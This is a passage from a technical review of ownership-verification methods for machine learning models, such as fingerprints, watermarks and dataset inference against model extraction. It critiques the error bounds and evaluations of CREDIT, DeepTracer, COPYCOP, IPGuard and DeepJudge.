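where h(p) = −p × log p − (1 − p) × log(1 − p). Each classifier computes its label from its embedding, so the embeddings must share at least as much as the labels do. A true value of 0.05 would mean that the two models gave the same label on only about a fifth of the images.

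If these scores come from CIFAR-10 classifiers, either the independent models were much less accurate than the victim or the estimator missed most of the shared information. It is plausible that the estimator missed it, because the embeddings have 1,024 coordinates and 1,000 points are very few for a space that large. If the independent models were much less accurate, the perfect scores would be much less impressive. The paper does not give their accuracy, and says only that they had "entirely different training configurations". A more demanding control would repeat the victim's training procedure on the same data with a new random starting point. Since the thief's queries came from the victim's training set, this control would also show whether the test detects copying or merely shared training images.

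### The size of the guaranteed errors

The two error bounds also assume the conclusion they are needed to support. The proof assumes that the average score of innocent models is below τ "by design" when bounding false alarms, and that a copy's average score is above τ when bounding missed copies. The rest of the argument limits only how much a score based on n images is likely to differ from its average. If an innocent rival's average were above τ, testing more images would make the false accusation more certain, as in dataset inference.

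Even if both assumptions hold, the bounds promise little at the scale of the experiments. The verification set contains 1,000 images. The value of k used for the main results is not stated, so 3, the smallest value tried, is a favourable choice. The constant is then

C = 2 × (2 × 3 + 1) × log 1,000 = 14 × 6.91 = 96.7.

An undisguised copy in one experiment scored 2.29. With a threshold halfway between that and zero, at about 1.145, each bound is

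exp( −2 × 1,000 × 1.145² / 96.7² ) = exp(−0.28) = 0.76.

The certificate would therefore guarantee only that the test's chance of flagging a model that isn't a copy, and its chance of missing one that is, are each at most 76%. With k = 10, both bounds rise to 97%. With k = 1, the smallest possible value, they would still be 22%.

Changing the threshold improves one bound at the expense of the other. With k = 3, lowering the false-alarm bound to 5% requires a threshold of about 3.74, well above the copy's score, so the test would miss the copy. Lowering both bounds to 5% at the halfway threshold would require about 22,500 images, more than twice the size of the CIFAR-10 test set. For the Word2Vec model, the same calculation with 1,000 test items gives bounds of 0.92.

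These are upper limits. The actual error rates at τ could be much lower, but the experiments don't measure them. AUROC measures only how well the scores rank stolen models above innocent ones, without using τ, so it could be perfect even if τ lay above every stolen model's score or below every innocent one's. According to Shen's slides, both error bounds stay low when σ is between 0.25 and 0.45. With the constant above, that would require scores much higher than the measured 2.29.

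The constant depends on a false claim in the proof, that an image can be among the k nearest neighbours of at most k others. The proof uses this claim to limit how much a single image can change the score. Three points on a line, at −1, 0 and 1, disprove it for k = 1, because the middle point is the nearest neighbour of both the others. In 1,024 dimensions, one point can be the nearest neighbour of all 999 others. This happens if each of the others lies at distance 1 from it along a separate axis, because they are then about 1.41 away from one another. Moving the central point could then change every term in the average. The mistake leaves the published bounds without a valid proof, though it does not show that the test's real error rate is high.

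The argument for adding noise is also inconsistent. Shen and colleagues choose σ by balancing the harm to the embeddings against the ambiguity of the verdict, which they expect to fall as noise increases. But their appendix sets the ambiguity to zero when there is no noise, on the grounds that the test is then perfect. If that were right, adding no noise would be best. They measure ambiguity by applying h(p), the function used above, to the error bounds. Because h(p) is zero when p is 1 as well as when p is 0, they treat an error bound of 1, which guarantees nothing, as complete certainty.

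*IPCert* (2023), an earlier certificate, gives a narrower guarantee. The owner adds random noise to the suspect's weights many times and takes the most common label that the resulting versions give each fingerprint or watermark input. The theorem guarantees a minimum match rate for any suspect whose weights are within a fixed distance of the victim's. This condition concerns the suspect's weights and does not assume the result of the test. It applies to a derived model with slightly altered weights, but not to an extracted copy.

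A similar guarantee for extraction would require proving that training on Q of the victim's answers pushes a copy's score above τ, however the thief uses those answers. CREDIT has no such theorem. Its formal definition covers copies made with at most Q queries, which includes a copy trained on a single answer. In its deployment advice, CREDIT promises to verify any copy made with at least 5,000 queries, even though a thief could collect that many answers and ignore nearly all of them.

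### Thieves who try to hide the copy

The first of two further experiments tests whether a thief could benefit from averaging out the noise. Sending the same image m times and averaging the answers divides the variance of the noise by m, but leaves the thief with fewer different images to learn from. When the thief was limited to a tenth of the available queries, a copy trained without repeats was 73.0% accurate. Repeating each query twice reduced accuracy to 51.3%, and repeating it ten times reduced it to 17.2%. Averaging is therefore a poor strategy when queries are this limited. A thief who could send ten times as many would face a different trade-off, and the experiment does not show whether CREDIT would recognise copies made by averaging.

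In the second experiment, the thief alters the copy to make its embeddings less like the victim's, within a set limit on lost accuracy. At the largest limit, 10%, accuracy fell from 73.2% to 69.5% and the score fell from 2.29 to 2.20, while the AUROC stayed at 1.00. Shen and colleagues call this a worst-case attack, although it reduced the score by only 4%.

A thief might do much better, without losing any accuracy, by replacing an unimportant coordinate of the embedding with a very large number computed from a scrambled code of the image and setting the final layer to ignore it. The classifier's answers would hardly change, but distances between embeddings would depend almost entirely on the scrambled number. The nearest neighbours would therefore be close to random, and the estimated mutual information should fall towards zero. The owner could greatly weaken the trick by rescaling every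 coordinate to the same spread before measuring distances, though the thief could respond by adding many such coordinates. The experiments include no attack of this kind.

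## The same methods in different evaluations

IPGuard separated every stolen image classifier from every independent one in the tests Cao and colleagues ran when they introduced it. In *CREDIT*, a method under the same name had an AUROC of 0.41 on one CIFAR-10 architecture, which is worse than guessing. Other well-known methods have had similarly mixed results. For five of them, the table lists results from the original papers, from tests by other groups, and from later papers that compared them with a new method. One of those later papers is *DeepTracer*, which Yang, Chen and colleagues presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. It introduces a watermark, and its team is different from the one that designed AnaFP.

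| Method | Evaluation | Data and theft | Tester's access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPGuard | Original: Cao and colleagues | CIFAR-10, derived models | labels | ARUC 0.94 |
| | Other group: Godinot and colleagues | ModelReuse and SACBench, extraction | labels | TPR@5% 0.64 (from probabilities), 0.12 (from labels) |
| | Rival: Guan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | AUROC 0.81 |
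| | Rival: *CREDIT* | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | AUROC 0.41 to 0.68 |
| Entangled watermark | Original: Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | 19% of key labels |
| | Other group: Lukas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, extraction | labels | kept from scratch, lost from a pretrained start |
| | Rival: Guan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | AUROC 0.97 |
| | Rival: *CREDIT* | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | AUROC 0.49 to 0.63 |
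| | Rival: Yang, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, six extraction settings | labels | 1% to 80% of key labels |
| Backdoor watermark | Original: *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength* | CIFAR-10, derived models | labels | no score for extraction |
| | Other group: Lukas and colleagues | CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, extraction | labels | lost |
| | Rival: Jia and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | 8% of key labels |
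| | Rival: *CREDIT* | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | AUROC 0.52 to 0.80 |
| | Rival: Yang, Chen and colleagues | CIFAR-10, six extraction settings | labels | 9% to 44% of key labels |
| Dataset inference | Original: Maini and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | labels | p about 10⁻⁴ |
| | Other group: Szyller and colleagues | CIFAR-10, an innocent model | labels | p about 10⁻⁸, a false alarm |
| | Rival: Hu and colleagues | CIFAR-10, the victim itself | queries only | p about 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁷ |
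| SAC | Original: Guan and colleagues | CIFAR-10, extraction | probabilities | AUROC 1.00 |
| | Other group: Godinot and colleagues | ModelReuse and SACBench, extraction | probabilities | TPR@5% 0.81 (from probabilities), 0.59 (from labels) |
| | Rival | – | – | absent from the AnaFP, *LiteGuard*, *CREDIT* and *DeepTracer* comparisons |

### Why the scores disagree

IPGuard's original evaluation covers only derived models. Cao and colleagues named distillation as one way a thief might adapt, but left extraction to future work for lack of resources. Guan and colleagues later tested IPGuard on both derived and extracted models. On CIFAR-10, its AUROC was 1.00 for fine-tuned and pruned models, 0.81 for extracted copies, and 0.54 for extracted copies that had also gone through adversarial training. The victim, the innocent models and the code were the same throughout, so the kind of theft explains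 the drop.

The original paper also shows how much the results depend on which innocent models are used as controls. Cao and colleagues compared IPGuard with fingerprints made using FGSM, a one-step method for changing an image until the classifier gets it wrong. On CIFAR-10, every stolen model matched at least 74% of the FGSM fingerprint. Random forests matched at most 9%, so an evaluation with only forests as controls would have shown perfect separation. But some independently trained VGG16 networks matched up to 78%, more than the least similar stolen model. IPGuard passed this harder check, since even the 50 networks with the victim's architecture and training data but different random starting points matched at most 9% of its fingerprint. In later tests, IPGuard's weakness is therefore mostly that it misses copies.

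Dataset inference has the opposite weakness. It flagged stolen models in both evaluations, but it also wrongly flagged independent models that Szyller and colleagues had trained on new images of the same kind.

Differences in code are harder to trace, but two of the comparisons overlap enough to check for them. Godinot and colleagues rewrote both SAC and IPGuard, and took all their adversarially trained copies from SACBench, the collection Guan and colleagues built. On those copies, the rewritten SAC detected every copy and the rewritten IPGuard detected 2%. Guan and colleagues reported AUROCs of 1.00 for the version of SAC that uses misclassified images and 0.54 for IPGuard. The two implementations broadly agree when the models are the same, so SAC's lower detection rate on plain extraction from labels probably comes from the ModelReuse copies. This agreement doesn't extend to *CREDIT*,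 because its version of IPGuard changes the victim model, which the original never does.

Evaluators who implement the entangled watermark faithfully must still choose the weight κ, and Jia and colleagues found that the choice of classes and the share of marked images also matter a great deal. Their CIFAR-10 victim was 0.4 points less accurate than one with a plain backdoor. Compared with unmarked models, Guan and colleagues' victim lost 4.0 points, and the one in *DeepTracer* lost 4.1. A larger loss of accuracy did not reliably produce a stronger mark, since the *DeepTracer* victim gave the target label to only 19% of the key images. On CIFAR-100, the *DeepTracer* victim was 7.4 points more accurate with the mark than without. A watermark is unlikely to help that much, so the marked and unmarked models probably differed in some other part of their training.

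The thief's data also differ between evaluations. Jia and colleagues' thief had the victim's answers to the images the victim was trained on, and Guan and colleagues' thief queried with a separate half of the dataset. Yang, Chen and colleagues tried three attacks. JBDA expands a small sample of training images by altering them, Knockoff queries with public images, and DFME trains a generator to invent queries instead of using real images. When the thief received probabilities, the CIFAR-10 copy made with Knockoff kept 44% of the abstract-image labels, and the copy made with JBDA kept 10%, the same as an unmarked model. Public images are more varied than altered training images, so they may reveal more of how the victim handles unusual inputs. Lukas and colleagues likewise found that marks survived better when the thief queried with images from another domain.

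The entangled watermark had the reverse pattern, scoring 13% on the Knockoff copy and 80% on the JBDA copy. The JBDA copy can hardly have inherited 80% from a victim that scored 19%. It was only 54% accurate and may have put unfamiliar images into the target class. An evaluator could check this by running the same attack on an unmarked victim and subtracting that copy's score. Jia and colleagues subtract the score of an unmarked model, but *DeepTracer* reports raw percentages.

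Finally, the metrics are not interchangeable. ARUC, which Cao and colleagues introduced, is

ARUC = average over all thresholds τ of min( R(τ), U(τ) ),

where R is the share of stolen models flagged and U the share of innocent models cleared. It reaches 1 only if there is a wide gap between the two groups. IPGuard's 0.94 on CIFAR-10 came from stolen models that matched at least 71% of the points and innocent ones that matched at most 9%, so the AUROC would have been 1.00. The ARUCs on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet were 1.00 and 0.98. An older attack for fooling classifiers, CW-L₂, produced fingerprints that scored 0.95, 1.00 and 0.99 on the three datasets. IPGuard's advantage over it was speed: making 100 fingerprint points for CIFAR-10 took 38 seconds instead of five and a half hours.

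AUROC and TPR@5% can be roughly converted. If the scores of stolen and innocent models follow normal curves of equal width, then

TPR@5% = Φ( √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC) − 1.645 ),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ, the cumulative normal distribution. IPGuard's AUROC of 0.81 on extracted copies would correspond to a detection rate of about 34%. The change of metric therefore accounts for much of the apparent fall from 0.81 to the 0.12 that Godinot and colleagues measured on copies made from labels, but not all of it. Their 0.64 on copies made from probabilities is higher than the conversion predicts, so the models must differ too.

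Whether a watermark's match rate supports an ownership claim also depends on the decision rule. The lowest match rate Jia and colleagues reported was 18.74%. They calculated that this rate would support a claim with 95% confidence after just under 100 queries, if innocent models matched 10% of the time. Yang, Chen and colleagues require a match rate of at least 20%, so the same watermark would fail their test.

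Even with the same method, results can depend on what the tester sees of the suspect model's output. When Guan and colleagues gave SAC only labels, its AUROC was still 1.00 on every kind of extraction. But when a thief had fully retrained the victim for a new task, its AUROC fell from 1.00 to 0, meaning that every innocent model looked more like the victim than any stolen one did.

### Recent claims of best performance

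*DeepTracer* claims state-of-the-art robustness to extraction. Like the entangled watermark, it ties the mark to the main task. The owner groups the classes into four clusters by their internal vectors and picks one typical class from each. Each key image is a mosaic of four shrunken pictures, one from each chosen class. Its label is the class to which an unmarked model gives the lowest probability. During training, an added loss term pulls outputs for the same class together and pushes outputs for different classes apart.

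The owner then simulates a theft of the model. A mosaic stays in the key only if the victim model and the simulated copy both give it the secret label and an unmarked model does not. The owner keeps the 2,000 remaining mosaics that the simulated copy labels with the highest confidence.

Yang, Chen and colleagues compared DeepTracer with nine other watermarks on Fashion MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested three attacks on each dataset, with the thief receiving either probabilities or labels, for a total of 18 settings. DeepTracer exceeded the 20% threshold in all 18, and its lowest score was 31.5%. The next best method, a 2018 watermark that uses unrelated pictures, passed in 10. MEA-Defender, a newer scheme, passed in 8, and the entangled watermark in 6. The unrelated-picture watermark also beat DeepTracer in two settings on Fashion MNIST, but its total overstates how well it works,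 because an unmarked CIFAR-10 model already matched 18.6% of its labels.

Most of the 18 copies of DeepTracer's models were poor, and only one would meet the five-point limit on lost accuracy that Lukas and colleagues set. On CIFAR-10, DFME produced a copy that kept 97% of the key labels but classified only 17% of ordinary images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. The Knockoff results are more relevant to an owner. The CIFAR-10 copy that Knockoff made using probabilities was 76% accurate, ten points below the victim, and kept 99% of the key labels.

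An experiment that removed parts of the method suggests that the mosaics are the main reason copies keep the labels. Copies kept 82% of the labels without the added loss term and 95% with it, and filtering the key raised this to 99%.

The evidence on false alarms is weaker. DeepTracer's unmarked models matched 0% of the key labels, but the filter removes every image to which an unmarked model assigns the key label. If the experimenters tested that same model, the filter guaranteed the result. The rate before filtering was only 0.07%, which is more reassuring. DeepTracer derives its 20% threshold from "numerous" marked and clean models but reports no false positive rate.

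The nine methods compared with DeepTracer were all watermarks. Including several simple ones was useful, but the comparison left out fingerprints and the baseline of counting shared mistakes. An owner would need those two comparisons to decide whether DeepTracer is worth retraining a model for.

In graph learning, *COPYCOP* (Nandakumar and Chakrabarti, 2026) claims to outperform existing watermarks and fingerprints. The victim models are graph neural networks, which take a network of linked nodes, such as a molecule or a set of citations, and return an embedding for each node. A thief can train a copy on these embeddings and then rotate, stretch or lengthen the copy's embeddings so that they no longer resemble the victim's but are just as useful.

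COPYCOP looks for a trait that such changes leave intact. The owner searches for graphs in which a small nudge to one node's features, in a particular direction, leaves the victim's embedding of that node almost unchanged. If the thief's output is a smooth function of the victim's embedding, the nudge should barely affect the copy either. For a suspect, the owner computes

β = average relative change at the victim's insensitive points / average relative change at random points.

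A copy should have a β close to 0. The experiments use a more stable variant based on percentiles, on which most independent models score around 50 out of 100.

The accompanying theorem assumes that, in any independent model, at least a share γ of the victim's insensitive points are not insensitive. If a copy reproduced the victim perfectly, an innocent model would pass all k checks with probability at most (1 − γ)ᵏ, which is 1.5% for γ = 0.1 and k = 40. This bound depends on the assumption, which experiments can support but the theorem does not prove.

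Nandakumar and Chakrabarti tested extraction on 14 datasets with five architectures. COPYCOP's average AUROC was between 0.89 and 1.00, depending on the victim's architecture. The only method compared with it in this test was PreGIP, a watermark, which averaged between 0.65 and 0.85. PreGIP scored higher than COPYCOP in 11 of the 70 combinations of dataset and architecture.

PreGIP's own check does not examine embeddings directly, so Nandakumar and Chakrabarti wrote a new score for it. That score ranked the models in exactly the wrong order in three combinations. When they replaced distance with cosine similarity, PreGIP's AUROC for one architecture fell from 1.00 to 0 on two datasets. Results this unstable are weak evidence of how well PreGIP works.

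The test sets may also have been small. COPYCOP's reported scores all fit multiples of 1/14 or 1/18, and PreGIP's scores fit multiples of 1/20. If these denominators are the numbers of pairs used to compute each score, the two methods were not tested on the same sets of models.

GrOVe, the one rival fingerprint, appears only in a separate test of altered embeddings. That test measures how often an alteration changes which of two models, one stolen and one innocent, looks more like the copy. COPYCOP averages between 1% and 10%, and GrOVe between 15% and 26%. But GrOVe cannot compare embeddings of different lengths, and Nandakumar and Chakrabarti count each of the three alterations that lengthen them as a 100% failure. On the other 17 alterations, GrOVe does better than COPYCOP on two of the five architectures, with 0.6% against 4.6% on one and 1.8% against 8.1% on the other. The penalty is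 reasonable if thieves can easily lengthen embeddings, but it accounts for much of the gap between the two methods.

Neither test includes a simple baseline. One such baseline, correlating the two models' embedding distances, would have been a useful check on *CREDIT* and would also suit graphs. Rotating the embeddings, scaling them evenly, shifting them or padding them with zeros would not change the correlation.

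DeepJudge is an earlier example of a broad claim. Chen, Wang and colleagues, in *Copy, Right?* (2022), argue that one fingerprint cannot cover every kind of theft, and combine six measures of distance between models. Four need access to the suspect's internals. Of the other two, one compares the class probabilities. The other builds images that fool the victim and computes

| suspect's accuracy on them − victim's accuracy on them |.

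The victim gets nearly all of these images wrong, so a small difference means that the suspect gets most of them wrong too. This is close to counting shared mistakes, except that the suspect's wrong answers need not match the victim's.

Chen and colleagues used demanding controls, giving the independent models the victim's architecture and training them either on the same images from a new random start or on the other half of the dataset. Across 30 fine-tuned or pruned CIFAR-10 models and 24 independent ones, each of the six measures had an AUROC of 1.00. However, the thresholds were set using the same independent models, so the correct verdicts on them are not a separate test of false alarms. DeepJudge classifies a suspect as stolen only if more than half the available measures indicate theft. When two measures are available, both must indicate theft, and only one is available when a service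 returns only labels.

Chen and colleagues tested DeepJudge on more than 300 models, using MNIST, CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a set of spoken commands. For fine-tuning and pruning, they compared it with three published defences that they describe as state of the art, none of which was a deliberately simple baseline. Such a baseline would have been hard to beat on derived models, since ordinary images identified every fine-tuned model in the later test by Godinot and colleagues.

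### Coverage of images, text and tables

The larger evaluations are the watermark study by Lukas and colleagues, the original dataset inference paper, *VeriDIP*, the fingerprint study by Godinot and colleagues, LeaFBench, *CREDIT*, *DeepTracer*, *COPYCOP* and DeepJudge. Seven of these nine tested an ownership method on extracted image classifiers. The exceptions are LeaFBench, which uses only text and has no purely extracted models, and *COPYCOP*, which uses only graphs. Only *CREDIT* tested extraction on text, with a single Word2Vec model, and only *VeriDIP* tested it on tables.

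Smaller studies cover some of the gaps. On text, they include the studies of the embedding watermarks and DistillTrace, and the tests of *ComMark* on film reviews and the class-feature watermark on DBPedia. On tables, *LiteGuard* and the study of hyperdimensional classifiers tested extracted copies. Jia and colleagues also extracted a speech model, and the copy gave the target label to 42% of the marked recordings.

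None of the methods in these comparisons has been tested against other methods on extracted models for images, text and tables. *LiteGuard* comes closest, comparing its method with earlier fingerprints on both CIFAR-100 images and a table of protein measurements. *VeriDIP* also covers images and tables, but compares its method with another only on images. *CREDIT* compares its method with four others on images, but reports no scores for those four on its text model.

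The baseline of Godinot and colleagues would be a natural starting point for a wider test. It needs only the suspect model's labels and some inputs with known correct answers, which are as easy to get for a topic classifier or a table of medical records as for photographs. It would be weakest on tables with only two classes, such as the Adult dataset.
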